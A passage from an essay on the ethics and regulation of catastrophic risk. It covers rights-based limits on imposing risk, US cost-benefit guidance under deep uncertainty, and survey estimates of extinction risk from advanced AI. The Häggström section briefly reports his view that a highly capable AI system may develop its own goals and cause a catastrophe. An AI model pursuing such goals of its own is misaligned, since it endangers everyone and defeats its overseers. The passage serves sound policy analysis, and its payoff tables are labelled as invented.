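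Costs may soon carry more weight in ordinary cases too. *What proposed changes to the Endangered Species Act mean for wildlife* (National Geographic, July 2026) describes four rule changes proposed by the Trump administration. The changes would make it easier for officials to consider economic costs when choosing which species to protect and how to protect them. Under Bishop's rule, cost is a reason to make an exception for a species that already has protection. If officials also weigh cost when deciding whether to protect a species at all, the law moves closer to the routine trade-offs that the standard was supposed to prevent.

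## Asking who bears the risk and whether they may be exposed to it

Hampicke asks for whom the cost of conservation is unacceptable, and the same question applies to dangers. Maximin, minimax regret and expected utility all rank options by how good or bad their outcomes are, as though a single person would experience them all. The rankings don't depend on who would be harmed, who would benefit, or whether the people in danger had any say.

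Hansson gives an example in which gas is leaking in the machine room of a chemical factory and only one person can repair the leak. If the manager sends him in at once, he will do the repair but has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion just afterwards. If the manager releases the gas outside, the repairman is safe, but each of 10,000 people nearby has a one-in-1,000 chance of dying. Expected utility favors sending him in, since that means 0.9 expected deaths rather than 10. Maximin does too, because the worst case is one death if he goes in and 10,000 if the gas is released. Hansson claims that a rational manager could still refuse to send one man to a nearly certain death, because it would be unfair to him and infringe his rights, but Hansson doesn't claim that the manager has to release the gas.

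### Taking a risk and imposing one

Hansson thinks the usual rules miss the moral question because they treat risks as things that simply exist, when in fact people take them, run them or impose them on others. If someone hopes to earn a fortune from a dangerous venture, it matters morally whether they stake their own life or somebody else's. A payoff table can't show this difference, because it may contain exactly the same numbers for an inventor who tests a device on herself as for one who tests it on a neighbour.

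Hansson sees the same gap in public debates. Supporters of nuclear energy stress how small the risks are, while opponents object to risking a calamity at all, so better estimates would not settle the argument. Professional risk analysts usually accept a risk if the total benefits outweigh the total risks, no matter who receives them. Hansson describes a polluting industry in Sweden that passes this test because the whole population gains from it, although the health risks fall entirely on the people living nearby, who get only a small share of the money.

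### How slight a risk can violate a right

An alternative is to give people rights that others may not trade away. Most theories of rights include a right not to be killed or injured. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a risk of such harm would still violate that right.

If any probability of harming someone is enough to forbid an act, almost nothing is allowed. Everyone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance that a resident will die in an accident, and everyone who heats a house with coal slightly damages other people's lungs. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem.

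Appealing to consent doesn't settle who may be exposed to a risk. If drivers needed the actual consent of everyone they endanger, each resident could veto all traffic, and Hansson expects people to block one another until they have created "a society of stalemates". Philosophers in the social contract tradition often appeal instead to what people would agree to under fair conditions. But Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about whether people in the original position would use maximin or expected utility. Until somebody shows that people who use different rules for risk would reach the same agreement, hypothetical consent only returns us to the decision-theoretic question of which rule to use.

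Another solution is to cancel the right when the probability of harm falls below some limit. Nozick objected that traditional theories of rights set no minimum size for harms that are certain. Stealing a pin violates the owner's rights, even though the loss is trivial. Hansson admits that a small chance of a large harm is different from a small harm, but he thinks that nothing in a theory of rights could determine where to put the limit.

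### Hansson's exemptions

Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, starts from a presumptive right instead of an absolute one. Everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, and the right holds unless something overrides it. The exemption problem is to say when that happens, and the same question is at the centre of his book *The Ethics of Risk* (2013). In his 2004 article, Hansson works towards an answer through five rules, each of which repairs a fault in the one before. People may expose someone to a risk only if:

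1. the risk produces a greater benefit for somebody;
2. the risk produces a greater benefit for the person exposed;
3. the person exposed gets a greater benefit, either from the risk itself or from a system in which several people run the same risk;
4. the risk is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage;
5. the system works to that person's advantage and is also equitable.

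Here is how the rules apply to road traffic and to a factory whose neighbours don't use what it makes:

| What has to justify the risk | Road traffic | The factory |
|---|---|---|
| A greater benefit for somebody | Allowed | Allowed |
| A greater benefit for the person exposed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A benefit from a system of shared, identical risks | Allowed | Forbidden |
| An advantageous social system | Allowed | Allowed if the neighbours gain enough from other people's risky activities |
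| An advantageous and equitable social system | Allowed if the system is fair | Allowed if the neighbours also get a fair share |

If a benefit to anybody is enough to justify a risk, the benefit to the factory's customers can justify poisoning its neighbours, which is the fault Hansson found in ordinary risk analysis. Requiring a benefit for the person exposed protects the neighbours, but it also rules out driving, because a resident of Stockholm gains nothing from most of the strangers who drive past. Driving becomes acceptable again once people can exchange permissions to impose risks. I may endanger you by driving if you may endanger me in the same way, and we are both better off than if neither of us could drive.

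That exchange doesn't justify the factory, since its neighbours impose no similar risk on its customers. But the neighbours may buy something from a distant second factory, whose own neighbours use the first factory's product. Each group then bears a risk that benefits the other. Hansson's fourth rule allows such exchanges, including much longer chains of them. If the first factory's neighbours gain nothing from anyone else's risky activities, the rule forbids the factory.

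The last repair concerns fairness. Hansson imagines a society in which a protected upper class benefits greatly from the dangerous work of a lower class, whose members are only slightly better off than they would be outside society. Everyone gains from the system, but the workers can still complain that their share of the gains is too small.

Most of the difficulty now lies in deciding what "equitable" means. Suppose a woman gains 100 units of well-being from all the risky activities in her society and loses 20 from the risks. A new factory opens next door, which lowers her well-being by another 5 and brings her no benefit. The system as a whole still leaves her 75 units ahead, so the rule can forbid the factory only by requiring that she get a fair share. If we instead required each new activity to benefit her, she could again object to nearly every car. A government using Hansson's rule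 has to decide which activities belong to one system, much as it has to decide which releases of a technology to count together.

Hansson calls the rule preliminary and says it needs more detail. Under it, the factory's owners have to give reasons why this particular woman should bear this risk, and showing that the factory's total benefits exceed its total risks isn't enough. Hansson also says that a good enough reason overrides her right without cancelling it, so the owners may still owe her something, such as filters on the chimney or a warning when the filters fail.

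### Why thresholds and payments are not enough

A rival solution accepts that every imposed risk infringes a right but denies that paralysis follows. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, points out that people may sometimes infringe rights. If you are away on holiday and I need a little of a drug you own to save my life, I may take it, though I will owe you compensation. I may not take it for a small pleasure, or if you need it to survive. McCarthy concludes that infringing a right is permissible when the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right-holder.

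He measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability. The greater the burden, the stronger the reason needed to justify it. Ordinary driving imposes so little expected harm that everyday convenience can justify it. Speeding needs a stronger reason, such as getting a badly injured person to hospital. Exposing somebody to high levels of radiation without their consent would be wrong in normal circumstances, whatever good it did.

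McCarthy prefers this to a right against high risks only, partly because a threshold leads to bad choices when many people share a danger. Suppose a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour has a one-in-100,000 chance of dying. If he pours it into a river, each of a million people has a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold lies between these two figures, only dumping it in the pond infringes a right. Yet using the river causes one expected death, 100,000 times as many as using the pond, and if the individual risks are independent, there is about a 63% chance that somebody will die. On McCarthy's view, using the river infringes a million rights, which together might make a stronger objection than the neighbour's. He admits that nobody has a complete theory of how rights add up.

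His solution has a drawback, which Smith (2024) illustrates in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* with the example of a toaster. Using one carries perhaps a one-in-billions chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. If this infringes the neighbour's rights, and wanting toast is enough to justify the infringement, then rights seem to count for very little.

Compensation raises a further difficulty for a right against being exposed to risk. McCarthy holds that, very roughly, anyone who infringes a right owes compensation to its owner. If people had to pay for every risk they impose, the toast-maker would owe a tiny sum to everybody in the building, and the cost of calculating and collecting such debts would bring back the paralysis. If people had to pay only when harm occurs, those who had merely been in danger would receive nothing for the infringement of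 their rights, and payment would come too late to help anyone who was killed.

Even living victims may be unable to claim compensation. Hansson compares three chemicals, each of which gives cancer to five extra people out of 1,000 exposed. The first causes a liver cancer that almost nobody gets otherwise, so doctors can tell who the five victims are. The second raises the number of leukaemia cases from 10 to 15, so it is clear that the chemical did harm, but none of the 15 patients can show that it caused their own illness. The third raises the number of lung cancers from 100 to 105, which no study of this size could distinguish from chance. A factory that had to compensate only proven victims would pay for the harm from the first chemical but not the third.

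### Defining risk by what is normal

Smith's main objection to both thresholds and sliding scales concerns Russian roulette. Suppose somebody puts one bullet into one of 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The chance of death is one in 600,000, and with enough revolvers it would be lower than the chance of death from making toast. But a bystander could rightly use force to stop the game, though not to stop someone from making toast.

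McCarthy explains the difference by saying that the player intends to impose a risk, while the toast-maker only foresees one. Smith answers with two cases. In the first, a man's toaster is broken and somebody offers him toast if he plays the game. He doesn't want to endanger anyone, but his action is hardly better than in the original case. In the second, a malicious man turns on his toaster only because it might kill his neighbour. His motive is ugly, but hitting him would still be disproportionate. Intentions therefore don't seem to explain the difference.

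Smith proposes that we instead measure risk by how much special explanation the harm would need, which he calls "normic" risk. The less explanation the harm would need, the higher the normic risk, and he thinks people have a right against high normic risks. The bullet has to be in some chamber, so nobody would need a special explanation if it were in the one that fired. The stranger's death is a normal result of the game, just as any sequence of numbers is a normal result of a lottery. A death from making toast would need explaining, and people would ask whether the wiring was faulty, why the fire spread and why nobody raised the alarm. On Smith's view, the player infringes the right however many revolvers there are, and the toast-maker doesn't.

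A careful driver would probably not infringe it either, since a fatal accident would normally involve some failure by the driver, the pedestrian or the car. The factory is different because, if its emissions vary from day to day and the higher doses make people ill, an illness among the neighbours needs no special explanation, however unlikely it is for any one of them. This may be too strict, because car exhaust also makes some people ill without anything going wrong, so even careful drivers might infringe it after all.

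The proposal has the opposite fault when harm requires a coincidence. Suppose a fence and a trespassing law keep people away from the polluted river, but so many people live downstream that there is still about a 63% chance that somebody will get in and be harmed. Each such injury would need a special explanation, so pouring the chemical into the river may infringe nobody's rights. Smith accepts this, and suggests that anyone who still thinks the river is the worse choice should appeal to something besides individual rights. This seriously limits the proposal's use for catastrophes, many of which would start with several unlikely failures at once.

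### Risks that people can control

In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) argues that the paralysis problem seems hard because philosophers have considered only the rights of those in danger. People who act have rights too, and a ban on every risky action would restrict their freedom too much. He therefore distinguishes risks that people may generally impose from risks that they may impose only for special reasons.

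Permitted risks include those that normally come to nothing and would do only moderate or fully repairable harm. Someone may drink coffee over a borrowed book if she is careful and can afford a new copy, but not if the book is a first edition with a dedication to the owner's grandfather. Some risks of death to individuals are also permitted, if the person acting can control them. Steigleder includes driving among these, provided that the driver pays attention and follows the rules of the road.

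Steigleder prefers this account of driving to one based on reciprocity, because pedestrians and cyclists may never drive, and it is hard to tell whether the different risks people impose on one another balance out. Hansson could reply that pedestrians benefit from ambulances and deliveries, but he would still have to work out the balance. Steigleder's own account also has a weakness, because even if each driver can control the risk, a government that licenses millions of drivers knows that some will be careless and that pedestrians will die. He recognises this and makes the state responsible for regulating drivers.

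Steigleder generally forbids risks that people can't control, such as pollution from the factory, but allows three exceptions. Those affected may give free and informed consent, the action may protect a more important right, or the risk may be unavoidable in a practice that leaves each of them better protected overall than they would be without it. In the last case, the community must also look after anyone who is harmed. So the neighbours can object if the factory only makes other people richer. An employer also can't rely on a poor worker's consent to breathing chemicals if ordinary safety equipment would remove most of the danger.

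Steigleder's theory doesn't depend on known probabilities. If someone finds a pistol, points it at another person and pulls the trigger without checking whether it is loaded, the act is wrong even if the pistol turns out to be empty. Its wrongness depends on the danger that a reasonable person would have had to assume. This makes the theory easier to use under deep uncertainty than McCarthy's sliding scale, which requires multiplying the harm by a probability.

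### When nobody can opt out

In most of these examples, some people are outside the danger. The factory's neighbours could move away, or its owners could buy them out. Häggström considers a risk to everyone. He imagines a taxi driver who asks a family whether he should jump over an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everybody in the car. The family would say no, but the driver did at least ask. Häggström thought Sam Altman of OpenAI might be risking the lives of eight billion people when he was deciding whether to release GPT-5 in August 2025, and Altman had asked few or none of them.

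Aaronson's Faust parameter has the same problem, since everybody else would share the danger that he was willing to accept.

Under Hansson's rule, AI developers have a better case than the factory's owners in one respect, because they would die in the catastrophe too. But people who run the same risk don't necessarily get the same benefit. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system has a 2% chance of killing everyone and will otherwise cure a certain disease. For a patient with a 60% chance of dying of the disease, the system lowers the risk of death to 2%. For someone with a 1% chance of dying of it, the system raises the risk from 1% to 2%. Counting expected deaths would allow the patients' gain to outweigh the others' loss. Hansson's rule would require the developers to show that the healthy person gets some further advantage, and a fair share of it.

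Under deep uncertainty they can't show this, because nobody knows whether the chance of catastrophe is 2%. The right is the default, so doubt counts against those who want to override it. Häggström similarly puts the burden of proof on developers. Without some limit, though, the argument would rule out every new technology with unknown effects. It is much more reasonable where the catastrophe is credible and nobody could compensate the victims afterwards.

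The rival theories also treat this case as harder than traffic. After extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Steigleder generally forbids risks of catastrophic harm even if they appear controllable, so a developer's confidence in its safety measures would not be enough. The developer would have to invoke one of his exceptions, probably by claiming that building AI protects everyone from something worse. He would accept very strong measures against catastrophic risks, unless the measures carry such risks themselves.

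On Smith's account, the answer depends on whether an AI catastrophe would need a special explanation. Häggström thinks a highly capable system may well develop its own goals unless people manage to prevent it. If he is right, a disaster would be a normal result of building such a system without knowing how to prevent this, and the builders would infringe everyone's rights even if the probability were low. Someone who thinks several working safeguards would have to fail first would call the same disaster abnormal. The two could argue about this without naming a probability, but their disagreement would hardly be easier to settle than one about probabilities.

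### Whether a vote can stand in for consent

In medicine, patients can refuse a treatment after doctors explain its risks. Häggström doubts that this model of informed consent works for projects that affect everybody. If each person can refuse, one objector among eight billion can stop the project, and such a veto would have blocked much of the technology that has made people richer. If people can't refuse, the word "consent" is misleading. He quotes a 2006 article in which Hansson says that a collective version of informed consent "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

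Häggström wants democratically legitimate collective consent before companies go ahead, partly because advanced AI would transform jobs and the rest of society even if it killed nobody. Such consent would require elections in which the risks of AI were a central issue and voters understood them, and in 2025 he saw neither condition met. He cites polls suggesting that many people in Western countries want to slow the race towards superintelligence, but answering a poll is very different from authorising or forbidding something.

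A vote has clear advantages over a decision by one company because it gives those in danger some control and the government that wins it can set and enforce conditions. McCarthy says that people who are about to infringe a right should normally seek consent, unless this would be too onerous. A company could not ask eight billion people individually, but it could wait for a legislature to decide.

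But a vote differs from consent. If 60% of voters choose to build a dangerous system, the other 40% face the danger without having agreed to it. Democracies often impose decisions on minorities, and this is easier to accept when the losers can win the next election and reverse the policy. They couldn't reverse extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. Most of the people at risk would also have no vote. The United States, where several of the leading AI companies are based, has about 4% of the world's population, so an American election could not authorise a risk to everybody else. An international agreement would cover more people, though many governments don't represent their citizens, and future generations can't take part at all.

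For these reasons, it seems better to add democratic authorisation to Hansson's rule than to replace the rule with it. A vote can settle who has the authority to decide, and the rule then limits what they may do to the people who were outvoted. After a 60% vote in favour, the other 40% could still demand a fair share of the benefits and every reasonable precaution.

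## Writing a worst-case analysis for a government agency

In the United States, a federal agency usually writes the detailed rules after a vote. Since 1981, agencies have had to give the White House a cost-benefit analysis of their significant rules. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explains how to write one in its guidance, Circular A-4. An official who wants to act against a catastrophe of unknown probability therefore has to make the case in a format that works best when the probabilities are known.

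### The guidance on missing probabilities

OMB issued Circular A-4 in September 2003. It covers "economically significant" rules, generally those that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year (Graham 2004, *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis*). An agency that can't estimate probabilities may present several scenarios without them, and add any information that suggests which is most likely. If the uncertainty could change the result, the agency should consider doing more research first, particularly when large or irreversible investments are at stake. If the agency can't quantify some benefits, it can calculate how large they would have to be to justify the cost.

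In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, the legal scholar Farber (2022) complains that the circular doesn't explain how to build the scenarios or how to use them. An agency could put "safe" and "catastrophic" scenarios side by side, as in the deploy/hold table, and still not know which option to choose.

OMB revised Circular A-4 in November 2023. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4* lists a lower discount rate, advice on who gains and loses from a rule, and advice on when to count effects abroad. Hay and Xie (2023) note in *Circular A-4* that the draft also expanded the guidance on uncertainty. LawAI, a legal research institute, asked OMB to go further on conflicting models and irreversible outcomes.

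The discount rate strongly affects how much a distant catastrophe counts in the analysis. The 2003 version uses rates of 3% and 7% a year, while the 2023 version used 2%, falling eventually to 1.1% for effects more than a century away. A $1 trillion loss fifty years from now counts as $34 billion today at 7%, $228 billion at 3% and $372 billion at 2%. According to the American Economic Association, one of the usual justifications for 7% was that it allowed for risk. But a higher rate makes a future loss count for less, so raising it is an odd way to allow for the risk of a catastrophe.

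On January 31, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), that required OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 one. The order also requires agencies to identify ten existing regulations to eliminate for each new one. Robinson, in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, also dates the end of the 2023 version to that month. It had applied to most final rules for only a few weeks. The 2003 version was still current in February 2026, when Cordes (2026) argued in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that it needed updating.

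More agencies now have to follow these procedures. Under the White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025), every agency without an explicit exemption had to submit its draft rules for review by April 21, 2025. Independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission were not previously subject to this review, so an AI rule from one of them would now need it. But officials at the Department of Transportation, which regulates self-driving cars, may skip the cost-benefit analysis if they can justify doing so by the expected impact or the need for safety, according to the National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026).

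### Farber's proposals

Farber wants agencies to stop treating deep uncertainty as an afterthought. His proposals amount to four steps:

1. Build scenarios that cover the credible outcomes, including catastrophic ones.
2. Explain why the agency can't give them reliable probabilities.
3. Compare the options under more than one decision rule.
4. Test which options hold up across the scenarios, and improve the ones that don't.

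To build the scenarios, Farber recommends collecting experts' judgements independently, extending existing trends, and looking at the same data under different assumptions. He follows the example of climate research, where researchers combine one set of scenarios for how societies might develop with another for how greenhouse gas concentrations might change. An agency studying AI could similarly separate assumptions about what AI models can do from assumptions about how companies and governments will behave. Farber also suggests that agencies share standard scenarios, so that people can compare results across rules.

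He drafted guidance for the explanation, which appears in Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022). The agency would state that it can't quantify an outcome's likelihood with reasonable confidence, explain why the outcome matters to the rule, summarise the credible evidence, and evaluate the outcome by generally accepted scientific methods. An unlikely catastrophe would qualify if credible scientific evidence supported it and the analysis didn't rest on "pure conjecture", a requirement close to Gardiner's realism condition.

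Farber adapted the wording from federal rules on environmental impact statements. From 1978, those rules required a "worst case analysis" when important information was missing. In 1986, the White House's environmental council replaced this requirement with the test of credible evidence because it thought the old requirement encouraged endless speculation. Farber chose the newer wording partly because agencies and courts already knew it. The council withdrew its rules in 2025, so this advantage has shrunk, though the court decisions can still help interpret the wording.

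### Comparing options for an AI rule

Suppose an agency is deciding whether companies must pay for independent safety tests before they release their most capable AI models. Here are four scenarios with invented payoffs, in billions of dollars compared with a ban:

| | Safe, modest benefits | Safe, large benefits | Dangerous, and tests would detect it | Dangerous, and tests would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
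| No rule | 100 | 1,000 | −2,000 | −2,000 |
| Tests | 94 | 994 | −6 | −2,006 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agency chooses the ban under maximin. It also chooses the ban under minimax regret, because the largest regret from a ban is 1,000, compared with at least 2,000 for each of the other options.

Farber is more interested in α-maxmin, Hurwicz's weighted average of the best and worst cases. He likes it because it requires only simple arithmetic and three judgements that politicians and voters can understand: the best plausible outcome, the worst plausible outcome, and how pessimistic to be. In the table, the agency issues no rule if the weight on the worst case is below one third and chooses the ban if the weight is above one third.

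α-maxmin never selects the tests, although they come within $6 billion of the best result in three of the four scenarios. The tests help only in the third scenario, which is neither their best case nor their worst, so α-maxmin doesn't count that benefit. Farber mentions a variant that also includes the expected value of the better-understood middle outcomes, but it requires more information about probabilities.

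Robust decision making, a method from the RAND Corporation, is better suited to this problem. Analysts use a computer model to calculate how each policy performs under hundreds or hundreds of thousands of combinations of assumptions. They pick the policies that do well across many of these combinations, then look for conditions common to the cases where those policies fail. They design new policies for those conditions and run the model again. The method includes favourable conditions as well as bad ones, unlike an ordinary stress test.

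In the example, the tests fail when they miss the danger. The agency might therefore add a staged release, in which a company first gives the model to a small group of users and regulators can withdraw it. Suppose this brings the total cost to $20 billion and limits the damage from a missed danger to $300 billion:

| | Safe, modest benefits | Safe, large benefits | Dangerous, and tests would detect it | Dangerous, and tests would miss it |
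|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and staged release | 80 | 980 | −20 | −320 |

The largest regret is now only 320, so the agency chooses this option under minimax regret. It also chooses this option under α-maxmin for any weight on the worst case between about 1% and 75%. Only maximin still favours the ban, so finding a better option has done more to settle the question than choosing between the rules did.

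Water planners who have used this method can simulate a reservoir fairly well, but nobody has a comparable model of an AI catastrophe. Counting the scenarios in which a policy succeeds also reintroduces probability. If analysts run 900 safe scenarios and 100 dangerous ones, and choose the policy that succeeds most often, they are treating danger as 10% likely.

### The probability at which a rule pays for itself

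An agency can often learn more from break-even analysis, which Sunstein also recommends. The agency calculates how likely a catastrophe would have to be for the rule to be worth its cost, and then asks whether the real probability is plausibly higher. If the rule costs *C*, the catastrophe would cost *L*, and the rule would prevent a fraction *e* of such catastrophes, the break-even probability is

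*p* = *C* / (*e* × *L*).

An agency could evaluate the $6 billion tests, without the staged release, against two sizes of catastrophe. One costs $2 trillion, as in the table. The other is human extinction, for which *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) cites Judge Richard Posner's "minimum estimate" of $600 trillion.

| Share of catastrophes the tests prevent | Break-even probability, $2 trillion loss | Break-even probability, extinction |
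|---|---|---|
| All | 0.3% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Half | 0.6% | 1 in 50,000 |
| One tenth | 3% | 1 in 10,000 |

If the tests would catch one danger in ten, the agency only has to judge whether the probability of a $2 trillion catastrophe is above or below 3%. The probabilities in the table depend heavily on what the agency includes in the cost. If delays from the tests also cost the country $54 billion in benefits, every probability would be ten times as high.

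The break-even probabilities for extinction are so low that almost any precaution passes if somebody can make extinction sound slightly possible. This is one of the problems Phillips-Robins tries to solve.

### The case for quantifying extreme risks

Phillips-Robins proposed amending Circular A-4 so that agencies would quantify catastrophic and existential risks as far as possible, instead of invoking a precautionary principle. He defines catastrophic risks as threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people. He also proposed an executive order requiring agencies to report every year on such risks, with experts' estimates of their probability and size. A separate set of non-binding principles would advise agencies not to ignore a risk merely because its probability fell below an arbitrary threshold.

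He thinks deep uncertainty is an incoherent idea in practical policymaking. Officials can't refuse to choose a policy the way people can refuse a strange bet, because even doing nothing is a bet that action would cost more than it achieves. Since officials rely on probabilities anyway, he would rather they estimate them carefully.

The need to choose is a good reason to do a break-even analysis, but it doesn't show, as he needs it to, that the agency can produce a reliable estimate. An official who requires the tests in order to prevent a $2 trillion loss is betting that the chance of preventing it is above 0.3%. The choice doesn't reveal whether the official would put that chance at 1% or 50%, or whether either figure has any basis.

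His objections to maximin are stronger but familiar. A regulator following it would reject a life-saving drug over a 0.001% chance of a serious flaw, and would get no guidance on pandemics because no policy can rule out the worst case. Farber also calls maximin a blunt tool, so these objections don't count against most of his own proposals.

Phillips-Robins also gives a political reason, that cost-benefit analysis is too entrenched to replace. This was more convincing in 2022 than it is now. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) describes a January 2026 rule on turbine emissions in which the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cleaner air. The agency said its old figures had conveyed more certainty than was warranted.

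He doesn't want agencies to rely on the numbers alone. Fat tails can make the results depend on arbitrary assumptions, and tiny probabilities of enormous losses can outweigh everything else, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Posner's example is a particle accelerator that some scientists thought had a minute chance of destroying the earth. If extinction is bad enough, even that chance might outweigh the experiment's benefits.

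Fanaticism is hard to avoid by ignoring small probabilities. A 99.999% chance of saving a million lives is better than saving one life for certain. A slightly smaller chance of saving vastly more people seems better still. Enough of these steps lead us to prefer a policy that will almost certainly save nobody.

Phillips-Robins answers that extraordinary claims deserve extra doubt, so an analyst should give more weight to what similar policies have achieved and less to a very uncertain estimate for a new one. In some statistical models, the expected value of a policy falls as its supporters claim a larger payoff. He would also require a convincing argument in words for any rule that depends on a small chance of an enormous loss. Both checks are sensible, but the first is hard to apply to a technology with no close precedents.

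### Where the two proposals disagree

Suppose experts put the chance that the safety tests would prevent a $2 trillion catastrophe anywhere from 0.1% to 2%. An agency following Phillips-Robins would try to reach a best estimate. If it settled on 0.8%, the tests would be worth $16 billion, more than their $6 billion cost, and the agency would adopt them if it could also justify them in words. An agency following Farber would say that it had no reliable estimate and compare the scenarios. It might then prefer the staged release, or the ban if it were pessimistic enough.

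The gap is much larger for extinction. If an agency thinks the tests have a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it, Posner's figure makes them worth $600 million, a tenth of their cost. Under α-maxmin with a weight of only 10% on the worst case, extinction counts as a loss of $60 trillion, and the agency bans the models. The decision then depends almost entirely on whether extinction is plausible enough to be the worst case. Phillips-Robins's result is just as sensitive to a probability nobody can check, since at one in 10,000 the tests would be worth $60 billion, ten times their cost.

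I think an agency should start with the break-even figure, because it requires less knowledge than a best estimate and, unlike α-maxmin, takes likelihood into account. If all the defensible estimates fall on the same side of the figure, the agency can decide without choosing among them. If they don't, Farber's search for a better option seems more useful than arguing over whether 0.8% is the right number.

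### What a reviewer should check

Whichever method the agency used, a reviewer should look for these faults:

- The agency treats benefits without a dollar value as if they were worth nothing. The Environmental Protection Agency still reports how much pollution its rules prevent, but someone who compares only the dollar totals will miss the health benefits.
- The worst case has no credible evidence behind it, or the agency demands stronger evidence for the technology's dangers than for the dangers of regulating it.
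- The agency assumes that the rule would remove the whole danger, which lowers the break-even probability.
- The costs leave out the benefits that people lose through delay.
- The agency compares only its preferred rule with doing nothing, and never looks for a cheaper or safer alternative.
- A different but equally reasonable discount rate or weight on the worst case would reverse the decision, and the agency reports only one.
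- The agency considers a single release when the danger comes from a whole series of them.
- The agency analyses the worst case when it makes a rule but not when it repeals one. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* reports that in October 2025 the acting head of OMB's regulatory office encouraged agencies to justify repeals with legal arguments instead of impact analyses. If ending the safety tests could lead to a catastrophe, the repeal needs a worst-case analysis as much as the original rule did.

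## Testing advanced AI against the conditions

When an agency includes human extinction among its scenarios, its decision depends almost entirely on whether extinction is plausible and whether maximin is the right rule to use. Gardiner's four conditions are meant to settle both questions. They apply to decisions rather than technologies, so one decision about AI could meet them while another fails. For example, whether to restrict the AI systems people use today is a separate decision from whether to let companies build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

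### How far apart the estimates are

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press article, describes the latest survey, which the group ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, leaving 1,580 respondents after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. The group thinks the sample probably underrepresents researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at such venues.

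The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a newer survey, from May and June 2026, but doesn't give the number of respondents. AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) forecast the risk of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They gave one forecast for slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another for rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

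Two older exercises are now mostly of historical interest. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, and 1,321 of them answered its general question about extinction, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report its results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). The table shows the spread of answers in December 2024 using quartiles from Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* These quartiles appear to come from the AI Impacts survey.

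| Survey | Outcome | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 10% | 1% to 25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, experts | Catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Not given |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Same as in 2024 | 5% | Not given |
| Tournament, 2022, AI experts | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.25% to 12% |
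| Tournament, 2022, superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Near zero to 1% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the outcomes differ and the general AI Impacts question has no deadline. But the disagreement within each row is large enough to affect a decision. Under the invented payoffs in the deploy/hold table, deploying is worth 89 if the chance of catastrophe is 1% and −175 if it is 25%. Individual answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). That study also asked 241 language models the question, but they were trained on human writing, so their answers are hardly independent of people's.

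The wording of the extinction question made little difference in 2024. The average answer was 18.3% for the general question and 18.2% when AI Impacts pooled all three versions. Wording made a much larger difference to the dates. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap suggests that many of these answers don't come from a settled view of the future.

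Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, says that "nobody knows how to estimate" the danger, but that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seems "not an unreasonable estimate" (quoted in International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

There is also evidence against the first condition. In the 2024 survey, 51% of researchers put the chance of the worst outcomes at 10% or more, so researchers disagree much more about how large the danger is than about whether it exists. Their estimates may be enough to decide on cheap precautions. At their most effective, the $6 billion safety tests break even at a probability of 0.3%, and the middle half of the researchers' estimates lies above that. An agency that trusted those estimates even roughly would not need maximin to justify the tests. The estimates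 are much less likely to settle whether to ban superintelligence, because the break-even probability for a ban depends on benefits that nobody can measure.

### Whether governments can use such numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on these estimates. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification that a reasonable sceptic could accept, and they know of only three ways to justify a probability.

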